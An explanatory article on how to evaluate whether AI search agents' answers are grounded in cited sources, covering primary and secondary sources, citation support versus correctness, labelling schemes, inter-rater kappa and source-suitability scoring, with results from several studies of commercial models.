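# Grounding of AI agents' answers: telling primary sources, secondary sources and the model's own knowledge apart

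## What it means for an answer to be grounded

An agent's answer is grounded if the content of a source outside the model, which the agent cited or at least retrieved, supports what the answer asserts. An agent is a language model that calls tools, especially web search, over several steps before it answers, as many models now can. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, and after training it can answer many questions without looking anything up. What it can state this way is its own knowledge, which researchers call parametric knowledge after the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.

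Suppose a user asks an agent how much Germany's economy will grow in 2026 according to the April 2026 edition of the *World Economic Outlook*, the forecasts that staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publish every spring and fall. The growth table in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) to that edition gives 0.8%. The agent can read the figure in that table, or it can find the Reuters story in which Martinez (2026) reported the same 0.8% from Berlin on April 14. It can also answer without searching. If the newest edition in its training data were the one from October 2025, it might well give 0.9%, the figure in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025). The agent could state all three answers with the same confidence. Any of them is an unsourced answer if it shows the reader no source, even if the agent looked the figure up.

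### How a search agent arrives at an answer

A model's own knowledge can enter at almost every step between the question and the finished answer. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) traced these steps in ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users and sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. Those models were released between February and May 2026, and at least OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer ones since.

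The agent first decides whether to search. On the 1,000 shared prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14%, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok-4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Some of this variation comes from the standing instructions a company gives its model. When Amani and colleagues gave an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 478 prompts instead of 634. That is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat, so most of the gap between the two comes from the models. When an agent does not search, everything in its answer beyond what the user typed comes from its own knowledge. If two people ask two products the IMF question, one may therefore get a figure that was looked up and the other a figure from the model's own knowledge, though neither chose which.

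An agent that searches usually turns the prompt into several short queries. In the donated conversations, the median ranged from two queries per prompt on Claude to four on Grok. Most words in the first queries come from the conversation, and later queries also take words from earlier results. A small share comes from neither. Amani and colleagues attribute that share to the model's own knowledge and found that it grows in later rounds, though they concede that they cannot separate the origins cleanly. An error can enter a query before the agent has read any pages. If the agent searches for "IMF Germany 2026 growth 0.9%", it will tend to find coverage of the October 2025 forecast, which will seem to confirm the figure.

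The search engine then returns a list of links, often with excerpts, so the choice of search engine strongly affects which sources the model can use. ChatGPT's engine returned about 14 links per query and DeepSeek's about five. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok but did not appear in Claude's. The agent then picks pages to open. Training can also influence this step, because the agent may prefer a site that was prominent in its training data, or stop at an excerpt that agrees with the answer it already had. An evaluator can follow events up to this point in the tool log, which records the agent's searches, the pages it opened and what they returned.

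The agent then writes the answer. Retrieved text and the model's own knowledge mix most freely at this step, and the log is least useful. Amani and colleagues split the answers into single claims and used LLM judges, language models that grade other models' output, to check each claim against the pages. The citation placed directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, and citations elsewhere in the same answer supported a further share. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited. Such claims are grounded in a retrieved source but not in a cited one, so a reader who follows the links will not find the support. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in anything cited or retrieved. These most likely came from the model's own knowledge, although some may have come from pages that the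 researchers failed to capture.

Last, the agent attaches citations. Some systems write the whole answer first and then look for pages to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that these citations cannot reflect how the answer came about. Other systems cite as they write, which is better but doesn't guarantee that the answer came from the cited page. Even the web address can come from the model's training. Amani and colleagues found that up to about 5% of the links in the answers they studied had not appeared in any search result.

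### Primary, secondary and specified sources

A primary source is the document or dataset in which a fact originates. A secondary source is a page that repeats, summarises or interprets a primary source. For the IMF question, the IMF's table is primary and Martinez's story is secondary.

Whether a page is a primary or secondary source depends on the question. Martinez's story is a secondary source for a GDP figure, but it becomes the primary source if someone asks what Reuters told its readers about German growth on April 14, and the IMF table is then of no use. The table isn't primary for everything in it either. Alongside its forecasts, it lists growth of 0.2% for Germany in 2025, a figure that comes from the national accounts of Germany's statistical office. An evaluator who uses a fixed list of "primary" websites will therefore mislabel some answers, however carefully the list is drawn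 up.

A specified source is the source that the question or the agent's instructions name. It is often primary but need not be, as when a teacher asks what the class textbook gives as the cause of a war. In the running example the specified source is one edition of one publication, so a figure from another IMF page or edition does not meet the request. The IMF's country page for Germany shows 0.7% for 2026, because it draws on an update from July. The IMF now expects 1.3% in its latest edition, the October *World Economic Outlook* (2026), according to *IWF hebt Prognose für deutsche Wirtschaft deutlich an* (2026) by the German news agency dpa-AFX. Martinez also described the April figure as a cut of 0.3 percentage points, which implies a forecast of about 1.1% between October 2025 and April 2026. In total, there are five genuine IMF figures for the same country and year.

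| Where the agent gets its figure | Growth in 2026 | Kind of source for this question | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, table in the April 2026 edition | 0.8% | Primary and specified | Yes |
| Martinez, Reuters, April 14, 2026 | 0.8% | Secondary | Yes |
| IMF, country page with the July 2026 update | 0.7% | Primary for the July forecast, not the specified source | No |
| dpa-AFX, October 13, 2026 | 1.3% | Secondary, for a later edition | No |
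| Own knowledge, from the October 2025 edition | 0.9% | None shown | No |

The IMF's country page is the wrong source only because the question is about a specific edition. The page comes from the right institution and is more recent than the April table, and it would be the better source for someone who just wanted the IMF's view in August.

A further question is source suitability, meaning whether this kind of source is credible enough for this kind of question. Most readers would accept a Reuters story as a source for an IMF forecast, but few should accept a forum post as a source for the dose of a medicine, even if the post copies the package leaflet correctly.

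### Correct, supported, and taken from the page

People who call an answer "grounded" may mean any of three things. They may mean that the answer is correct, meaning that it agrees with the reference answer, whatever the agent cites. They may mean that it has citation support, meaning that the cited page contains what the agent's sentence asserts. Or they may mean that the agent actually took the answer from that page. An answer can have either of the first two properties without the other, and it can have both without the third.

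*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a widely used definition of citation support, called "attributable to identified sources". A statement meets this standard if an ordinary reader, looking at the source, would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [statement]". The source need not contain the statement word for word. In the paper's example, an encyclopedia paragraph says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. It supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, because a reader can work out his age from the dates. The sentence "he was 25 years old" must first be expanded, using the surrounding conversation, so that it can stand alone. The standard deliberately leaves the truth of the statement and the quality of the source to other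 measures.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, applied this standard to products already in public use. In February and March 2023 they put 1,450 queries each to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, and 34 human annotators checked the answers against the cited pages. Every statement about the world needed a source, even if it was common knowledge. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for perplexity.ai.

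Annotators also tended to find answers more helpful when the citations were less accurate. That pattern comes from only four systems, but Liu and colleagues had a plausible explanation. Bing Chat, which had the most accurate citations, often copied sentences from its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution, which its citations supported but which did not answer the question. The percentages describe the products of early 2023, not today's agents. Liu and colleagues also noted, in their discussion of limitations, that a verifiable answer is not necessarily true, and this still holds.

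Correctness and grounding can therefore combine in four ways. In the examples that follow, grounded means supported by a page that the agent retrieved.

Ideally, a claim is both correct and grounded. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, has an agent retrieve a text on the side effects of aspirin. The agent reports stomach irritation, bleeding and possible kidney trouble at high doses, all of which the text lists. It then adds that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients, which is true but not in the text, so Commey scores the whole answer at 75% for support.

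Like the remark about heart attacks, a whole answer can be correct but ungrounded. In another of Commey's examples, the question is who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, and the only retrieved text is a biography of Shakespeare that mentions *Hamlet* and no other play. The agent answers "William Shakespeare". Commey counts this as a failure, even though it serves a reader who only wants the name, because the reader cannot check the answer against the sources and because an agent with this habit will answer just as readily when its own knowledge is mistaken. When told to use only the supplied sources, the agent replies that they do not contain the answer. This is called abstention, which means declining to answer or stating that no adequate source was found. The drawback is that the reader doesn't get a fact that the model could have supplied.

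An answer can also be grounded but wrong. Suppose a museum changes its opening hours but leaves an old page online, and an agent repeats the old hours and links to that page. The answer passes the test of Rashkin and colleagues because the page supports it, but a visitor who relies on it may find the museum closed.

The remaining case is an answer that is both wrong and ungrounded. Commey imagines a customer asking whether a software company's Business plan includes single sign-on, a way of logging in to several services with one account. The retrieved page lists shared workspaces and priority support but does not mention single sign-on, and the agent answers yes. If the plan does not include it, the answer is false and unsupported. This can happen even when the agent cites an excellent source. The IMF's April table has a second German figure for 2026, 0.7%, which compares the last quarter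 of the year with the last quarter of 2025. An agent that reads the wrong column will report 0.7% as the year's growth, although the page it links to gives the correct figure in another column.

None of the four cases establishes the third property, whether the agent took its answer from the page. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The agent may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have known the answer from training and then picked a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output looks the same in both cases, unless the agent chooses its citation carelessly, for example by citing a page on Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the agent retrieved the document,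 the document supports the statement, and it had a causal influence on the statement. Other authors, including Commey, use "faithfulness" for support alone, so readers comparing studies need to check which definition each one uses.

When a single answer is right and its link is good, how the agent reached it mostly doesn't matter. But suppose an agent remembers the 0.8% figure from training, searches anyway, finds Martinez's story and cites it. It gets a perfect score, but that score doesn't show how the agent will handle the October edition, where its remembered figure is out of date and only reading the page will help. To find that out, an evaluator needs at least the tool log and a second run of the same question closed-book, with all search tools removed.

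## Sorting answers by where they come from

To compare how often different kinds of answers are right, an evaluator first has to group the answers by source. Four labels are enough for most purposes: specified source, other primary source, secondary source and unsourced. These labels describe only the kind of source an answer cites. The evaluator records in separate columns whether the answer is correct and whether the cited page supports it.

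### Five decisions

The evaluator first removes abstentions, because they contain no answer to label, and then works through five questions for each remaining answer.

1. Did the user's question or the agent's instructions name a source? The evaluator needs the full text of both. If neither names one, the next question is number 3.
2. Does the answer cite that source? The evaluator needs the answer text and its links, and has to open the links, since an address on the IMF's site may lead to the April table or to the July update. If yes, the label is "specified source".
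3. Does the answer cite another primary source? Here the evaluator also needs to know where the fact originates. If yes, the label is "other primary source".
4. Does the answer cite a secondary source? The evaluator needs the linked pages. If yes, the label is "secondary source".
5. Does the answer show no source at all? Then it is "unsourced".

An answer to the question about Germany's growth that links to the Reuters story is classed as "secondary source". An answer of 0.7% that links to the IMF's country page is classed as "other primary source", even though it is wrong.

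Evaluators should settle where a fact originates before any agent answers, so that no answer can sway the decision. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) did this while building 100 research tasks, grading the sources behind its reference answers from T1, for primary sources, down to T4. T1 sources made up 61%, and another 24% were research with a published method or formal datasets. When no primary source is public, the evaluator should note this, because a secondary source is then the best an agent can cite.

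*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer decision tree built on the same principle. A judge is given the question, the retrieved pages, and the answer with its links. It checks whether the main claim cites a relevant page, whether at least two cited sources support the claim, and whether those sources go back to independent origins. Later checks cover how the answer handles agreement and conflict between sources. The judge stops at the first failure, and the number of that check becomes the label. Each answer therefore gets exactly one label, but the label doesn't record what the remaining checks would have found. Likewise, in the five decisions above, the label "specified source" doesn't show whether the answer also links to a forum post.

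An evaluator can answer all five questions without the tool log. The log is used for a separate entry beside the label, which records whether the agent opened the cited page, only saw it among the search results, or never retrieved it. How much of this entry an evaluator can fill in depends on the product. OpenAI's web search tool for developers records each search, each page opened and each search within a page. Gemini Deep Research returns only a report and its links, according to *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), so the entry stays blank. Researchers who run their own agent can keep far more. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) stored the extracted text of every page its agents opened, the page's final address and whether the download had worked.

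The links listed with an answer are not always citations. If a developer turns off inline citations in xAI's search tool, the output may still list sources the agent came across while searching, without tying them to any part of the answer. An evaluator who counts these as citations will label unsourced answers as sourced.

### Whole answers or single claims

Suppose an agent gives a forecast of 0.8% with a link to the IMF's April table and adds, without a link, that the forecast in October 2025 was 0.9%. If the evaluator labels the answer "specified source" as a whole, the label won't show that the 0.9% figure has no link, so each claim needs its own label.

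Sentences also have to be split into individual claims, because a sentence often contains several, and a single verdict would not show which of them the sources support. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search feature, split sentences for this reason.

Counting claims treats every claim as equally important. If an answer links to sources for nine remarks about the German economy but not for its growth forecast, it is 90% sourced, even though the forecast is the one figure the user asked for. The percentage also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the text into claims, so studies that split it differently are hard to compare.

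For questions with a short answer, a sensible compromise is to label only the claim that answers the question, which Zhao and colleagues call the "core claim". Long reports need a label for each claim. A few studies count citations instead. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) sorted nearly 600,000 citations from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, to find what kinds of institutions each encyclopedia relies on. Counting citations suits that question but cannot detect statements that have no citation.

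### "Unsourced" and "from own knowledge"

A reader can see whether an answer is unsourced, but the text alone can't establish whether it came from the model's own knowledge. An agent may read 0.8% in the Reuters story and leave out the link. Amani and colleagues found uncited search results behind many claims, which suggests that this is common. An agent may also produce a figure from its own knowledge and attach a link to a page that happens to give the same figure.

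The tool log narrows down where a figure could have come from. If the agent made no tool calls, the figure came from either the user's text or the model's own knowledge. If a search returned the figure, the agent may have read it there or known it already. Amani and colleagues identify links that came from the model's training, but they call this identification approximate because outsiders cannot inspect what a model has learned. The evaluator should therefore keep the label "unsourced" and write "probably own knowledge" beside it, with the evidence for that guess.

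### Hard cases

A copy of the primary document on another site counts as the primary document if it is complete and the right edition. A reader can check the April table just as well on a university's server as on the IMF's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues apply the same rule. When Wikipedia cites a biography of Stalin through a scan at the Internet Archive, they classify the book and ignore the host. They also classify an opinion piece on a newspaper's site as opinion, even though the site mostly carries news. The host is still worth noting because copies may lack later corrections.

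An encyclopedia page that quotes a primary source is a secondary source, even if the quotation is exact, because an editor chose the passage and the reader cannot see the text around it. If a citation gives a book's author, title and page numbers and only links to an encyclopedia article about the book, Mehdizadeh and colleagues count the book as the source. For an agent, the log entry matters more than the citation here, because the agent can copy such a footnote from Wikipedia without retrieving the book.

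If the agent saw only a snippet, the short excerpt in a list of search results, the label stays the same because the reader can still follow the link, but the log entry should read "not opened". In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models given identical search results answered between 2.6% and 76.0% of questions without opening a page. Across the seven set-ups, 6.4% of answers from snippets alone were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the agent had opened. The agents chose when to open a page, so some of that gap may come from differences between the questions. The agent may also have seen more than a line or two of a page marked "not opened". Where a system's search results were encrypted, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* could not determine how much of a page the search had already delivered.

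A dead link may point to a page that no longer exists or to an address the model invented. If the log contains the page's text, the evaluator can label that text. If not, the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, may have a copy. If neither has the text, the evaluator counts the claim as unsourced, because the reader has nothing to check, and notes the suspicious link. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) used the Wayback Machine to check more than 220,000 links from commercial models and agents. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not work, and 3% to 13% had no archived copy and probably never existed, though some of these may have been real pages that the archive missed.

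A source named in prose without a link counts as cited if the name identifies one document, as "the statistical appendix to the IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook*" does. An answer that says only "according to the IMF" is unsourced, because the IMF has published several figures for the same year. The grading form in *DailyReport* (2026) allows for sources without a link by recording a reference and its web address separately and letting the address be empty.

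When an answer mixes several kinds of source, the evaluator labels claims with different sources separately. A claim with several links gets the label of the highest-ranking source that supports it, since the reader can use that one. A calculated claim gets the label of its weakest input. For example, if an agent states that the IMF cut its forecast by 0.1 percentage points between the October and April editions but links only to the April table, the reader cannot redo the subtraction, so the claim is unsourced.

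Several links may also have a single origin. Ten newspapers that carry the same Reuters story, for example, count as one secondary source. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that had passed a correctness check. In 85 of them (33.2%), the cited pages did not go back to two independent origins.

The original source may also be unreliable. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 cases about invented places and people in which every page ultimately relies on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in 96% of cases, while GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. The label "secondary source" doesn't show whether the original source is weak, so the evaluator should note where the chain of citations ends.

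### Two published schemes

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) sorts answers by how the system produced them. The agents query a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a film award and its winner. One question is which American directors have worked with winners of the Oscar for best actor. The answer's state is "structured" if database queries produce all of it, "synthesis" if the queries produce a list of directors and the model picks out the Americans from memory, and "parametric" if the model answers without any database evidence. Relying on memory is risky even for the last step. In the paper's illustration, a model keeps the British director Tom Hooper on the list.

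The three states have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the average weight is the knowledge-grounded rate:

grounded rate = (structured answers + 0.5 × synthesis answers) / all answers

The rate is 70% for 60 structured, 20 synthesis and 20 parametric answers out of 100, and also for 40 structured and 60 synthesis answers, so an evaluator should publish the three counts along with the rate. The weight of 0.5 for synthesis answers is a convention and does not mean that half of each answer came from the database.

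The results show why a separate measure is useful. Liu, Zhou and Wang report correctness as F1, which falls when an answer leaves out correct items or includes wrong ones. These are their figures for GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025, on WebQSP, a set of mostly simple questions:

| Method | F1 | Grounded rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no database | 47.7 | 0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no database | 46.4 | 0% |
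| Plan-on-Graph, an earlier database agent | 64.0 | 63.3% |
| The new method | 78.0 | 90.4% |

On a harder set, the new method's grounded rate fell to 69.1% and its F1 to 57.8. Liu, Zhou and Wang also multiply the two measures into a single score, which was 70.5 for the new method on WebQSP. This score can mislead because it doesn't measure how often an answer is both grounded and correct. If half of the answers are grounded and half are correct, the score is 25% whether the correct answers are all grounded or all ungrounded.

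*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, a benchmark that labels each step of an agent's written reasoning. A step is grounded only if the search results the agent had at that point directly support every factual statement in it. Experts annotated more than 1,800 steps from 190 records, and GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 28,493 records. All the agents used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, and some had extra training for search.

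Ranking agents by the accuracy of their answers can give a different winner than ranking them by their share of grounded steps. ASearcher was the most accurate, with an F1 of 39.8, but the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt had the highest average share of grounded steps, at only 0.27. That model's F1 was 36.0.

The share of 0.27 understates how well the agents ground their claims, because the judge must count a step as not grounded if it contains only a plan, such as "next I will search for the winner", which asserts nothing that a source could support. This rule helps explain why planning steps scored below 0.2 for every agent, while ASearcher reached 0.56 on steps that summarise evidence. A third label for steps without factual content would avoid the problem.

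Labeling individual steps reveals problems that don't show in the final answer. An agent in SeekBench had to say who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother*. Its search returned a page that named the winner, the comedian Jack Dee, but the agent wrote that it still had to find the winner and searched again. It eventually gave the right name, so an evaluator who looked only at the answer and the retrieved pages would have found nothing wrong.

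The three-state model of Liu, Zhou and Wang is easier to adapt to web search agents than SeekBench is, because it allows for answers that are partly looked up. However, their system records when it falls back on the model's memory, and most web search products do not. SeekBench works with ordinary text but needs a judge to read every step. Neither scheme covers whether the evidence was primary or secondary, or what the reader gets to see.

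### Checking that two labellers agree

If two people apply the same rules to the same answers and get different labels, the results depend on who did the labelling. The simplest test is to count how often they agree, but they would sometimes agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

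A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this invented example, two labellers sort 100 answers to questions that specify no source:

| | B: primary | B: secondary | B: unsourced | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: primary | 52 | 7 | 1 | 60 |
| A: secondary | 2 | 21 | 2 | 25 |
| A: unsourced | 1 | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| Total for B | 55 | 30 | 15 | 100 |

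They agree on 52 + 21 + 12 = 85 answers. By chance, both would choose "primary" with a probability of 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33, "secondary" with 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 and "unsourced" with 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.4275. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.4275) / (1 − 0.4275), or about 0.74.

The table is at least as useful as the number because it shows where A and B disagree most. A calls seven answers primary that B calls secondary, perhaps because B does not accept copies on other sites as primary. The two should agree on a rule for copies and then label a new sample.

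The same 85% agreement means much less when nearly all the answers are primary. If A labels 90 answers primary and 10 secondary, and B labels 91 primary and 9 secondary, chance agreement is 0.828 and kappa is only about 0.13. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that two models, Gemini Flash 3.6 and Claude Opus 5, agreed on only 81.8% of 400 citations, but kappa was 0.79. Their citations were split evenly among eight categories, so chance agreement was only about one in eight.

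Kappa also depends on how hard the sample is. When the two models agreed on a citation, two human coders agreed with each other 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. When the models disagreed, the humans agreed only 30% of the time, with a kappa of 0.23. Running two models is therefore an easy way to find hard cases for people to review, though people may disagree on them too. In SeekBench, kappa was 0.81 among human experts and 0.69 to 0.75 between the LLM judges and the experts. Shao and colleagues had first dropped or merged categories with a kappa below 0.5, which makes a scheme more reliable but may remove distinctions that matter.

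Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. Zhao and colleagues have ordered labels, so they use a weighted version in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance between two labels. If we treat "primary", "secondary" and "unsourced" as equally spaced, weighted kappa in the invented example is about 0.81, because most disagreements are between adjacent labels. Equal spacing is hard to justify for these labels, so ordinary kappa is the safer figure to publish.

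A high kappa does not prove that the labels are right, especially when both labellers are models. Jiao and colleagues asked twelve models to tell first-hand reports from relayed ones in a chain of people passing on a fact. Four made no mistakes, but five repeatedly called relayed reports first-hand. GPT-4o-mini did so for 41 of 60 relayed reports, even when it had an explicit list of who had told whom. Two such models could agree while calling many secondary sources primary, so an evaluator should also test each model on answers whose origin is known.

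## Judging whether the source is good enough for the question

The label "secondary source" covers both a Reuters story about an IMF forecast and a forum post about the dose of a medicine, so an evaluator also has to judge whether the source is good enough for the question.

A list of reliable sites doesn't work as a shortcut for judging sources, mainly because a site can be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. Programmers treat Stack Overflow, a forum where they answer one another's questions, as an authority on error messages, but it isn't a safe source of medical advice. Many sites also host pages of very different quality. YouTube, for example, has both central bank press conferences and strangers' stock tips. No list would be long enough, either. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the same 120 questions to ten AI search products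 in March 2026, and the answers cited 6,356 different sites.

### A matrix of subjects and source types

An evaluator can score combinations of subject and source type instead. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, sort every cited page into one of ten subjects and one of six source types. Each of the 60 combinations has a score from 1 (unsuitable) to 5 (suitable), and a citation fails if it scores 2 or less. These are six of the ten rows:

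| Subject of the page | Official | Research | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Code and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Technical | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

"Official" includes governments, intergovernmental bodies, universities and accredited nonprofits. "Research" means peer-reviewed papers and excludes preprints, which authors post before review. Forums score 1 for medicine because anonymous contributors have no clinical accountability, and 5 for code because other programmers have tested the answers. Companies score 2 for medicine because they have something to sell, although regulators require them to disclose certain facts.

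Of the 60 combinations, 13 fail, and seven of those involve blogs or social media. A model's failure rate therefore largely measures how often it cites them on serious subjects.

Suitability is also separate from whether a source is primary, so an evaluator needs to label both. A drug maker's leaflet is the primary source for what the leaflet recommends, but company pages on medicine score a 2 in the matrix.

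A less obvious problem is that the judge chooses the row by the subject of the cited page rather than the subject of the question. If someone asks whether a dog's antibiotics are safe for people and the agent cites a pet owner's blog, the judge may file the blog under everyday life, which includes pets. The citation then scores 4, even though the question is medical. An evaluator who reuses the matrix can avoid this by choosing the row by the subject of the question.

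To check the scores, Seo and colleagues asked 100 specialists, ten per subject, to rate the six combinations in their own field. The specialists' average ratings differed from the matrix by a mean of 0.33 points and never by two or more. The agreement is close, but a single point separates a fail from a pass. Company pages score 2 on science and 3 on technical subjects, and changing either score would reclassify many citations.

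GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, assigned the labels. On test samples of 200, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 83.5% of subjects and 83.0% of source types, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.80. The score depends on both labels, and if their errors are independent, both are right for only about 69% of pages (0.835 × 0.830). The scores are probably right more often than that, because many wrong labels give the same score as the right ones and the samples contained extra pages from rare categories.

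### What ten models cited

Seo and colleagues built CiteTrace, a dataset of 11,200 questions, 400 from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose communities on subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance and home improvement, where a good answer takes expertise and companies have an interest in what people believe. Between March 26 and April 9, 2026, they gave the title of each question to ten models from five companies, with a short instruction to search and answer. The models, which are now older ones, returned about 1.27 million citations, of which 761,495 could be checked.

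Blogs and social media made up 29.2% of the checked citations, company pages 21.1%, official sources 17.5%, wikis and forums 13.5%, news 9.9% and research papers 8.8%. Overall, 27.1% of citations came from an unsuitable type of source. The rate was 38.3% for pages on medicine, law and finance and 21.1% for other subjects. Part of that gap comes from the matrix, which classes 8 of the 18 combinations of subject and source type as unsuitable for those three subjects, but only 5 of 42 for the rest.

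The overall failure rate of 27.1% also depends heavily on the cut-off. Exactly a third of the citations scored 3, so counting a 3 as a failure would raise the rate to 60.4%, while counting only a 1 would lower it to 5.6%. Comparing models on the same matrix is therefore more informative than the overall rate itself.

The overall failure rate of 27% is also uncertain because Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the 396,670 pages that the models cited. They call their failure rates lower bounds, because forums and blogs blocked their software more often than other sites did. But the missing pages could also have made the measured rates too high. About a quarter of them were PDFs or office files, a common format for official documents and research papers, and many of the missing forum pages may have been about code, where forums score 5. If every unchecked citation came from a suitable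 source, the overall rate would be 16%. If none did, it would be 56%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true rate could be some way above or below 27%.

Seo and colleagues also checked whether each page supported the text that cited it. In 30.6% of citations it did not, because the page either omitted the claim (24.5%) or touched on it only loosely (6.1%). Oddly, that figure excludes the 1.1% of citations that reversed the page's claim and the 7.1% that overstated it.

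| Model | Unsuitable source type | Page does not support the claim | Official sources | Blogs and social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 42.3% | 41.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.3% | 44.9% | 31.2% | 13.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.6% | 42.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 24.8% | 40.5% | 19.8% | 26.7% |
| Sonar (Perplexity) | 30.0% | 34.1% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
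| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.1% | 33.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.1% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 31.8% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | 31.5% | 18.0% | 13.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% | 13.1% | 11.8% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.5% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are near opposite ends of the table. GPT-5 mostly cited suitable sources, but the judge often could not find its claims on the pages it cited. Claude Haiku's claims were usually on the cited pages, but it cited blogs six times as often as GPT-5 did. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku warned of dizziness and fatigue and cited a fitness app's blog, which contains the warning but is a poor authority on medicine.

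The difference in support is less certain than it looks. One printed example of a GPT-5 fabrication concerns the claim that 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% did not die and cited a page from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The judge marked this as fabricated because 99.4% does not appear on the page. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which implies a survival rate of 99.4%. The page therefore supports the figure by the standard of Rashkin and colleagues, which accepts an age that a reader can work out from two dates.

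The method may also make Claude look better than it is. For the OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity models, Seo and colleagues compared each page with the last two sentences before the citation mark. For the Claude models, they used the output field "cited_text". In their example about giving blood, the text from that field matches the fitness blog almost word for word. If the field holds quotations from the page instead of Claude's own sentences, the judge was partly comparing pages with themselves. The suitability scores don't have this problem, because they depend only on the page.

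Seo and colleagues conclude that models that represent their sources faithfully tend to choose worse sources. That pattern comes mostly from the two OpenAI models. For each of the other eight, between 24.6% and 33.5% of sources are unsuitable, regardless of how well the cited pages support the claims.

A third measure is whether a page's purpose fits the question; an advertisement, for example, is a poor fit for a factual question. Only 5.1% of citations failed this test. The share of answers with at least one citation that failed any of the three measures ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for the reasoning version of Grok. These shares are high partly because the models averaged between 5 and 13 citations per answer, and an answer is counted if even one of them is weak.

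An answer that relies on an unsuitable source isn't necessarily wrong. Asked how much vitamin A a gram of fish oil contains, all ten models reached the same conclusion, although some cited marketing blogs. Seo and colleagues did not grade the answers for correctness, so their data cannot show how much more often answers from unsuitable sources are wrong.

### Grading the page itself

Because the matrix looks only at the type of source, a doctor's carefully referenced blog fails and an outdated government page passes. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, grade individual pages instead. They use eight measures, each with a score from 1 to 5:

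- relevance to the question
- factual accuracy, with top marks for pages that back their claims with primary sources
- neutrality
- freshness
- a named author with verifiable expertise
- openness about who owns and funds the site
- the site's reputation
- a clear layout without intrusive advertising

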